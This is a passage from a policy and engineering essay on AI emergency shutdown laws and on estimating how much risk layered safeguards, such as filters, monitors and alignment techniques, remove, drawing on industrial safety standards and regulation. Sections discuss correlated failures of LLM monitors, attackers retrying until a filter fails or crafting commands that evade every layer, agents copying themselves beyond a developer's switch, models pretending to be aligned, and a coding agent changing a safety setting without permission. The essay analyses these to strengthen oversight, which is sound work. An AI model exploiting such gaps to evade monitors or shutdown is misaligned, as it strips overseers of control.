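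In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let companies, not the government, decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected that as another delay.

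The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance, although the heads of several AI companies were calling for the industry to slow down. Democratic senator Mark Warner said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September. It does not yet require a shutoff but asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days later, Newsom named four advisers to help with the recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists two proposals under consideration. One would require companies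 to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models. The other would place independent assessors inside those companies, building on California's new law on independent verification.

### Disruption and overreach

The most practical objection to emergency shutdown is that it also harms people uninvolved in the incident. The June suspension of Fable 5, for example, cut off every user because of an order that covered only foreign nationals. Lieu's office cites the episode in support of the bill, because the Department of Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" to get a model shut down. A law written for emergency shutdowns could have offered narrower options, but it wouldn't have given Anthropic a way to check users' nationality.

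Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. The thresholds in the House bill largely address this concern, since very few companies earn $500 million a year from one such system. A small company that makes a prescription tool would not have to build a kill switch, but if its tool runs on a covered model, the tool would stop working when that model is shut down.

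Graduated measures are the main reply, and they should work reasonably well when the source of the trouble is clear. If one customer's agents are causing damage, the developer can suspend that account while everyone else continues. If the fault is in the model itself, the developer may need a broad measure, and how much that disrupts users depends on the backup. An earlier version may not be able to do the same work, and it may share the fault. Hospitals and other users who can't stop safely therefore need their own fallback, tested before an emergency. The bill directs DHS to consider backups but doesn't require hospitals to have them.

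Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that a shutdown capability will help the industry. He says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can stop their agents will be able to use them in riskier markets. He may be right, but developers may then take more risks, like the drivers with better brakes in Hansson's example. A kill switch improves overall safety only if it prevents more harm than the extra risk-taking adds.

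### Who should control the switch

A government could misuse the power to shut down an AI system, for example to punish a company that had criticised it or to silence a service before an election. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

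The House bill answers these questions, but some of its provisions are very broad. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover a coding agent that changes a safety setting without permission in order to finish a task faster, a problem that should be fixed but is not a national emergency. The proportionality requirement should rule out a full shutdown in such a case, but DHS would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

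As checks on DHS, the bill requires it to report each order to Congress and gives the company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration or 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. But a request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and it fails automatically if DHS doesn't answer within five days. This makes sense because a shutdown that waited for an appeal would come too late, but a company could lose a week of business to an unjustified order before any court looks at it. Narrower triggers, or orders that expire after a few days unless a judge extends them, would reduce this risk without slowing the first response.

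Kennedy's approach avoids this danger by leaving the switch with companies, but then the people who decide on a shutdown lose money from it. A third option is for companies to write down specific conditions under which their systems stop automatically, with the government intervening only if a company fails to follow its own rules. Neither side could then easily change the decision during a crisis. This is closer to a chemical plant's logic unit, though it would work only for dangers that someone can define in advance.

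### Copies beyond the switch

A developer can stop only the copies it controls, not those that other people run from published or stolen weights. An agent that copied itself to a server abroad would create the same problem. DHS would have to consider how companies make their models' weights available when it updates its definitions, but no rule can enable a developer to shut down copies on computers it doesn't control.

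The usual reply is that large models need a lot of hardware, so a data centre operator can disconnect the machines that run a rogue copy, and a network operator can block its connections. This works only if somebody can find the copy and the operator cooperates. It will probably also become harder as smaller computers run more capable models. For the worst cases, Vermeer has explored the much more speculative option of sending other AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system, though those agents would need their own off switch.

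A national AI kill switch also can't turn off systems running in other countries. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the title continues "created in the US", which suggests the argument that a country can't protect itself by switching off its own systems while others build more powerful ones. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch for complete protection, but a much weaker one against having a switch at all. A British switch could still stop a model running in Britain or cut a foreign system's connections to British hospitals and banks.

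## Measuring how much risk safeguards remove

An emergency shutdown reduces risk only if it works when needed. Engineers call each time a safeguard is needed a demand, and the chance that it fails to work is its probability of failure on demand. If a shutdown valve fails to close 1 in every 100 times the pressure gets too high, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01. The valve prevents 99 of every 100 accidents that would otherwise happen, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

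### Failure on demand and integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these ranges for safeguards that act only when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
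| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A shutdown valve's probability of failure on demand depends on how often the valve is tested. If it has a 2% chance of sticking in any year and is tested yearly, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the probability is 0.02 × ½, or 0.01. With monthly tests, it falls to about 0.0008. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides, lists automatic diagnostics as another way to get credit for reducing risk, since they also shorten the time a fault stays hidden.

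Software fails because its design is wrong for certain inputs, not because it wears out, and it fails every time those inputs occur. Its probability of failure on demand is therefore the chance that the next demand is one it handles wrongly, which depends as much on the demands as on the software. This is why IEC 61508 requires a disciplined development process, and a low probability of failure alone does not qualify a system for a safety integrity level.

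HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that engineers use the probability of failure on demand for systems that seldom have to act, and the failure rate per hour for those that act often or continuously. A filter on an AI service may face thousands of dangerous requests a day, so it belongs to the second type. But most AI studies report the share of dangerous requests that a filter misses, which is easier to measure than an hourly rate.

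### Multiplying the layers

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often harm gets past a set of safeguards. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event begins, then multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand.

Suppose an AI agent helps to run a chemical plant and sends ten hazardous commands a year. A filter misses 1 in 10 of them, the plant's automatic shutdown system fails 1 time in 100, and an operator who reviews the commands misses 1 in 10. The expected number of harmful events a year is:

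10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is one every 1,000 years, which the company can compare with the highest rate it will tolerate.

If the operator sees each command next to the filter's risk rating and relies on that rating, the operator will approve any hazard the filter misses, because the filter will have rated it low. The operator then adds no protection and is left out of the calculation, which gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01, or one harmful event every 100 years. An operator who can also release commands that the filter has blocked may increase the risk. If the operator wrongly releases 1 in 10 blocked hazards, the figure rises to 0.019.

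Dependence of this kind is common. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, notes that the method requires every layer to be independent of the others and of the normal control system. Operators often run the process as well as protect it, and they may read the same sensor that the control system uses, so a wrong reading affects both.

The inputs can be wrong too. Process engineers often assume that a trained operator misses 1 alarm in 10, but the testers in Anthropic's study of human approval missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. At that miss rate, an independent operator would lower the plant's estimate only from 0.01 to 0.0086. The number of hazardous commands is probably the least certain input. If an update makes the agent send 100 a year, the harm rises tenfold even if every safeguard works as before.

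Even so, the calculation is useful because it makes designers estimate how much risk each layer removes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers for AI systems without working out how much each one helps.

### Failures with a shared cause

Giving a dependent layer full credit is too generous, and giving it none is often too harsh. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. For two safeguards of the same kind, let p be the probability that either one fails on demand, and let β be the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other. The probability that both fail is approximately:

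(1 − β)²p² + βp

Here (1 − β)²p² is the chance that both safeguards fail for separate reasons, and βp is the chance that a shared cause disables both. If p = 0.05 and a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the chance that both fail is 0.002 + 0.005, or about 0.007. That is nearly three times the 0.05², or 0.0025, expected if the safeguards were independent.

The effect grows as the safeguards improve. The table shows how many times less often a pair fails than one safeguard alone.

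| Failure probability of each safeguard | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 51 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91 | 10 |

A second safeguard cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable it is. At β = 0.1 the limit is ten, and a larger reduction requires a lower β. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, recommends safeguards that measure different physical quantities and use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For instance, a detector's cooling failure can be detected through flow, pressure and temperature. HSE also recommends physical separation and independent maintenance, since a technician who services both sensors could calibrate both wrongly.

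The same thing happens with the valves. exida, a safety consultancy, gives a version of the formula for parts that engineers test at intervals. If λ is the yearly rate of dangerous failures and T the number of years between tests, the average probability that both valves are stuck is:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The division by 3 arises because, when both valves stick in the same year, the second sticks after eight months on average, leaving the plant unprotected for the last four. Lundteigen and Rausand use the same one-third of the test interval in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. For two valves that each have a 2% chance of sticking in a year, with yearly tests and β = 0.1, the result is 0.0011, about 90% of which comes from common causes. The second valve therefore makes the plant about nine times safer; if the valves failed independently, it would make the plant 75 times safer.

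IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β for electronic hardware. It has nothing similar for language models, so researchers have to measure how often models fail together.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much risk software removes by checking an AI agent's actions before they run. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for dangerous patterns in the text of a command. The others were language models that judged the command. Yang ran them on 560 actions that should have been blocked.

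| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model failed almost independently, but the two models' failures were correlated, and adding the second model only halved the number of misses. These figures give a β of about 0.46 in the beta-factor formula, far higher than the 0.1 in the examples above.

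How well a check performed alone was also a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Yang gave the rule set extra rules for cloud services, which cut its own miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself but still caught a few that the models let through. A company that compares monitors only by their individual scores could easily buy one that adds little to its existing checks.

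The result for the rules may overstate how well they work, because their developers had added rules after some of the test cases exposed gaps. On a set of actions from unfamiliar areas, the rules missed 52.9%. On another outside set, where every check missed most cases, pairs made up of the rules and a model were only about halfway from full dependence to independence. Yang also couldn't tell how much of the models' overlap came from a shared weakness and how much from actions that are hard for any model to judge. The distinction doesn't affect the risk calculation, because the harm gets through either way, but it does affect the remedy, because a different model won't help with a case that is hard for all of them.

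Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one statement relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. For k models whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

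People often disagreed about these questions, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli allowed for differences in difficulty, but these explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind current ones.

Better models won't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this, because accurate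 models would agree on the true answer and be marked wrong together. The similarity is still a reason not to assume that two models make independent errors because different companies built them.

Two other papers suggest that combining models helps, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, the gain was less than half of what independent failures would give, and depended mostly on which models the researchers combined. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

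For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of those 15 models was right. A safety system can make use of this by stopping an action if any one monitor flags it, rather than waiting for a majority. Harm then gets through only when every monitor misses it. However, false alarms also add up. If each of five monitors wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless actions, together they flag 5%. A designer would therefore do better with two monitors that work differently, such as fixed rules and a model, than with five similar models. Designers also have to repeat the measurement after each update, because a retrained model may share mistakes with the other monitors that the old one did not.

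### Shared weaknesses in alignment training

How much risk developers remove by combining alignment techniques, the methods used to make a model's own goals and behaviour safe, also depends on whether the techniques tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures were independent, the probability of all ten failing would be 0.0000000001. If the techniques always failed together, it would still be 0.1, and nine of the ten would be useless.

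Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: rewarding answers that people prefer, rewarding answers that another AI prefers, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Each could fail if:

- capabilities grow very far or very suddenly;
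- the model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals;
- narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The techniques with the fewest weaknesses reduce a system's capability the most. One proposal, Scientist AI, is to build systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals. Such systems would probably be less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have a strong reason not to use them.

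Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques of moderate cost. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal signals linked to traits such as honesty. It could be fooled by a model that learned early to deceive, but it does not depend on people's ability to judge answers. Together the two techniques cover most of the failure modes on the list, though Dung and Mai find that both could still fail if training generalises badly.

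This analysis is useful for finding gaps, but it can't provide a value for β. Its entries rest on argument rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Two techniques may also share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. The comparison leaves out monitors, permission limits and shutdown systems. These controls are the most obvious way to avoid the shared weaknesses, because a spending cap, for example, works whether or not a model is pretending to be aligned.

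### How much testing can establish

These calculations need a failure probability for each safeguard, and the usual way to estimate it is to test the safeguard. If a safeguard's true failure probability is p, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is about 3/n, so statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper bound. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 1%.

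A tester needs about 30 tests without a failure to show that a safeguard meets the minimum for integrity level 1. Level 2 needs about 300, level 3 needs 3,000 and level 4 needs 30,000. One failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure probability from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so level 2 then needs about 470 tests instead of 300.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the demands the safeguard will face in use. Three hundred rewordings of one dangerous command are closer to one test than to three hundred independent ones. The tester must also recognise every failure and restart the tests if the developer changes the safeguard in a way that could affect the result.

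Testing two layered safeguards separately takes fewer tests than testing them together, but it doesn't show how often both fail. Suppose a company tests each safeguard 300 times and concludes that each fails at most 1% of the time. It could multiply those rates to get 1 in 10,000, but only by assuming that the failures are independent, which the 600 tests can't establish. To check this, the company would need to test the second safeguard on demands that the first one misses. If the first misses 1%, collecting 300 such demands takes about 30,000 tests, as many as testing the pair directly. Expert attackers can find misses faster, but those misses may not be typical.

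Measuring the risk of rare accidents can take an impractical amount of testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much would be needed for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

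At the same speed, a modern fleet of 2,500 cars could cover the shorter distance much faster, in about six months. The companies change their software more often than that, however, so they would have to argue that miles driven with the old version still count for the new one. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they are much easier to test for. But a low injury rate doesn't rule out a rare and deadly flaw, like the one that made the Cruise car drag a pedestrian.

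Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a more general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a tester starts with almost no idea how reliable a program is, then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is roughly:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is only 50%, so a tester who has seen a program run for a year without a failure can give it only even odds of another year without one. Aircraft makers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion hours. Watching a program for a billion hours would take 114,000 years, or 114 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

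A tester could reach such a figure sooner by starting with strong grounds for confidence, such as a careful development process, a good record for similar products or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini examined such evidence and concluded that none of it could justify a figure that extreme. A good process makes errors less likely, but nobody knows by how much, and a proof may start from a wrong specification.

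The argument applies more strongly to AI, because learned systems have no complete specification and their developers change them often. It is still feasible to support modest claims, such as that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary dangerous requests. The practical lesson is to design systems so that no learned part has to be much more reliable than that. In a plant, a separate shutdown valve similarly reduces how reliable the control computer has to be.

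### When the demands come from an attacker

A failure on demand of 1% sounds good for a filter, and for accidental hazards it may be. An attacker, however, can choose the demands and repeat them. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The rule of 3/n also applies to an attacker's tries. A filter can pass 300 tests without a failure and still have a failure rate of 1%, in which case an attacker needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of getting past it. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% raises that number to about 3,000, which a program can make quickly.

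Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who sees how the filter responds can improve each one, making later attempts more likely to succeed. Once an attempt works, the attacker can reuse its wording, for which the probability of failure on demand is close to 100% rather than 1%. Even one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, the rate in Anthropic's latest bounty programme, can therefore be enough for an attacker to get past the filter repeatedly.

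Attackers can also look for inputs that defeat every layer at once. Yang's rules and models failed almost independently on actions that were not designed to evade them, but Yang warns against treating this as protection from someone who targets their shared gaps. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and word it so that the models misjudge it too.

A defender can limit the number of tries. If a service closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker has about a 10% chance per account of getting past a filter that fails 1% of the time, and needs around 30 accounts for the full 300 tries. Identity checks make those accounts harder to get. These measures don't change the filter's failure rate, so a test of the filter alone doesn't measure their effect, even though they may remove more risk than a slightly better classifier would. They don't help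 with a model that people run on their own computers, where the number of tries is unlimited.

Engineers can still use the layer calculation for accidents, but they should not enter a test result from ordinary traffic into it as if that result also covered attacks. For attacks, the expert effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a more informative measure.

### AI inside safety functions

Safety standards have only begun to deal with these problems. The main guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints unchanged. It notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright, and it sorts possible uses by how much the safety function depends on the AI:

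| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions, as with some diagnostic tools |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated so that it can't affect it |

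A separate scale classifies the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose values they set by hand. Class II needs extra methods to fill the gaps in those standards. For Class III, no known methods are enough. Deep learning models are likely to be Class II or III.

The report accepts Class III technology only at level D. For every other level, it states that no set of methods yet known reduces the risk enough. It also assumes that AI at levels A to C stops learning once development ends, because a system that keeps learning soon differs from the one engineers tested.

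In the chemical plant, a filter credited with stopping 9 in 10 hazardous commands is part of the safety function, at level A1. If the filter is a large language model, it would probably be in Class III, and engineers would have no accepted way to justify that credit. Without that credit, and with an operator who relies on the filter, only the shutdown system counts, so the estimate rises from 0.001 to 0.1 harmful events a year. The company can still install the filter, which would probably prevent some accidents, but can't use it to argue that the plant is safe.

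The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The agent that runs the plant fits this description if it sends hazardous commands. To treat it as level D, engineers would have to isolate the shutdown system and restrict the agent's commands so tightly that the safety argument holds whatever the agent does.

For systems that include AI, the report describes arrangements much like the Simplex architecture: a backup built without AI, a supervisor that keeps outputs within safe limits, or several AI components whose outputs the system compares. A monitor may also use AI, but engineers then have to consider how independent it is of the system it monitors. Where several AI components do the same job, the report suggests using different developers, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware for each. These are sensible ways to lower β, but the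 report doesn't quantify each one's effect.

It also doesn't treat a human supervisor as a sure solution. In one example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road can't see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements to comply with. ISO and IEC are now turning it into a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain the requirements. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists it in *Artificial intelligence* as a project that began in February 2025, and it was still a project in May 2026. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will give examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a page from the Serbian standards institute, ISS.

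In February 2026, ISO listed proposals to divide PAS 8800, its existing document on AI in road vehicles, into a series of several parts (ISO, 2026). According to ISS, the part on definitions became a registered project later that year. The series will cover dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by AI errors.

BSI describes TS 22440 as including only general considerations on how security threats affect safety. A manufacturer could follow it closely and still have to work out how well its safeguards would withstand an attacker who tries 300 times.

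## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A good estimate of the residual risk doesn't settle whether a company should go ahead. The chemical plant in the previous section had an estimated 0.01 harmful events a year if the operator simply relies on the filter. Better evidence can make that estimate more accurate, but whether people should have to accept one harmful event a century also depends on who could be hurt, what they gain from the plant and what it would cost to make it safer. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) cites an ISO definition under which the acceptability of a risk depends on "the current values of society".

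Regulators generally use three kinds of test, according to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They can fix a limit that nobody's risk may exceed, compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, or demand state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances. HSE combines the three because each has a weakness when used alone. Fixed limits encourage decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Cost comparisons set no upper bound on the risk to any one person. A strict state-of-the-art rule would require furniture factories to be as clean as those that produce medicines.

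### Fixed limits

HSE divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further precautions unless they are reasonably practicable. Risks in between are tolerable if the company keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

The upper limit for a person's yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. HSE describes these limits as guidelines to be applied with common sense.

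Suppose a quarry uses self-driving trucks, and each worker near them has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of dying in an accident with one. That is exactly the limit for workers, so the quarry might just be allowed to continue if it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. If the trucks also use a public road and expose someone who lives beside it to the same risk, that is ten times the limit for members of the public, and HSE would normally consider it unacceptable, however useful the quarry is.

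| Yearly risk of death | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | At the limit | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 5,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 50,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| 1 in 2 million | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable |

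The stricter limit for the public makes sense because workers receive wages and training and can, at least in principle, leave. But even for workers, meeting the upper limit is not much of an achievement. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about a 4% chance of death over a 40-year career. HSE says the limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the actual annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in British farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction.

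The verdict also depends heavily on the estimate. Suppose the chemical plant has 20 workers, and each harmful event kills one of them at random. The previous section gave three estimates for the plant, depending on how much credit engineers give to the filter and the operator:

- 0.001 events a year, or a 1 in 20,000 risk for each worker, which is tolerable with reasonable precautions;
- 0.01 events, or 1 in 2,000, which is still tolerable but much closer to the limit;
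- 0.1 events, or 1 in 200, which is unacceptable.

A limit on individual risk can also allow too high a chance of a large accident. HSE therefore has a separate limit for a single major industrial site. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If 100,000 people live nearby and share the risk equally, an accident that kills 50 of them at that frequency gives each person only a 1 in 10 million chance of death a year. That individual risk is well inside the broadly acceptable region, even though the site is at the limit for large accidents.

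Public concern can override both kinds of limit. In the late 1990s the average risk of death from gas in British homes was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still acted against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because these landlords put tenants at greater risk to save money.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the two limits, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost too much for what it achieves. British regulators call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a test from a 1949 English court case, a company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely greater than it.

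HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, reduces the procedure to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An answer to the second can use this ratio:

proportion factor = cost of the precaution / value of the harm it prevents

A company that stopped at a ratio of 1 would be treating money and safety as equal. HSE expected companies to accept a higher ratio as the risk rose. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum of 10 but says it is unclear how the ratio should rise towards that figure.

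Suppose a better shutdown system would cut the plant's expected deaths from 0.01 to 0.001 a year for 20 years, preventing 0.18 deaths on average. At the guidance's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, the benefit is £297,000. If the system costs £1 million, its cost is about 3.4 times the benefit. The company would probably have to buy it if each worker's risk were 1 in 2,000, close to the upper limit, but might not have to if the risk were only slightly above 1 in a million.

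This value is a planning figure for small reductions in many people's risk, not the price of a particular person's life. HSE uses higher values for deaths that people especially fear. Companies must also follow established good practice whatever their own calculations show, so a plant must guard a machine even if it runs for only a few minutes a day.

ALARP is probably the most useful of these tests for ordinary accidents, because it makes a company list the precautions it has rejected and give reasons. It works less well for AI, which has little established good practice to serve as a minimum. A regulator also has to check the company's figures, since a company that underestimates the harm can make almost any precaution look too expensive.

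### Comparison with what the system replaces

Developers can also ask whether an AI system is safer than the person or machine it replaces. HSE uses a version of this test when choosing between new measures, which should improve or at least maintain standards of health and safety. The comparison is attractive because it doesn't require agreement on what risk society should tolerate in general. If people already accept human drivers, a self-driving car that kills fewer people seems hard to object to.

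However, the result depends on what the developer compares. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 for human drivers. If low fares lead people to travel more, and 1.5 billion automated miles replace 1 billion human-driven miles, expected deaths rise from 10.9 to 12 even though each mile is safer. The developer would also set a stricter standard by comparing the fleet with sober, experienced drivers instead of all drivers.

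An average can also hide new kinds of accident. Most human drivers who felt they had hit someone would stop and look before pulling over, which the Cruise car in San Francisco did not do. A good overall record shouldn't excuse a developer from making a cheap, obvious fix for such a flaw. Comparison with people is therefore best used as a minimum standard, alongside the ALARP questions. When an AI system does something that nobody did before, there is no human record to compare it with.

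### Weighing risks against benefits

In medicine, the person who bears the risk usually also benefits. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, therefore considers whether a device's benefits justify the risk that remains. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that, under this standard and the EU's medical device rules, the manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and the overall balance must then be acceptable.

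ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current in surgery. Lowering its power would reduce the risk of injury, but below a certain level the unit would no longer work. The manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power that far, because the patient would lose more than they gained.

The same reasoning applies to a controller that adjusts noradrenaline for critically ill patients. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, its dosing errors cause 2 deaths, but it prevents 10 that would have occurred with manual adjustment. A fixed limit of 1 death in 10,000 patients would ban a device that saves a net eight lives per 1,000. But if a cheap alarm would prevent one of the two deaths without affecting the benefit, the manufacturer should still add it, because a favourable balance doesn't justify an unnecessary risk.

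Whether the manufacturer may also consider its own costs is more controversial. The 2009 edition of ISO 14971 treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. The European Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition said that manufacturers had to reduce all risks without "room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew how far to reduce risks. Some consultants told their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

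Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a rule this strict makes companies less honest about where they stop reducing risk, and the consultants' advice supports this argument. Manufacturers show that they meet the rule by using state-of-the-art measures, which in this field often means current good practice. Cost probably still influences the decision through what the industry adopts, but nobody has to defend the choice.

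### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to use measures in this order:

1. eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
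2. where appropriate, add controls for the risks that they can't eliminate;
3. give deployers, the organisations that use the system, the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

This closely follows ISO's order for machinery. For a sepsis dosing tool, the provider might first disconnect the tool from the pump, then block doses above a limit, and finally warn doctors about patients for whom the tool is unreliable.

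Article 9 then requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, as well as the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it gives no number or other standard for this judgement. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, the article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this would leave out a serious risk that none of those measures could reasonably reduce, even though such a risk might justify not releasing a system.

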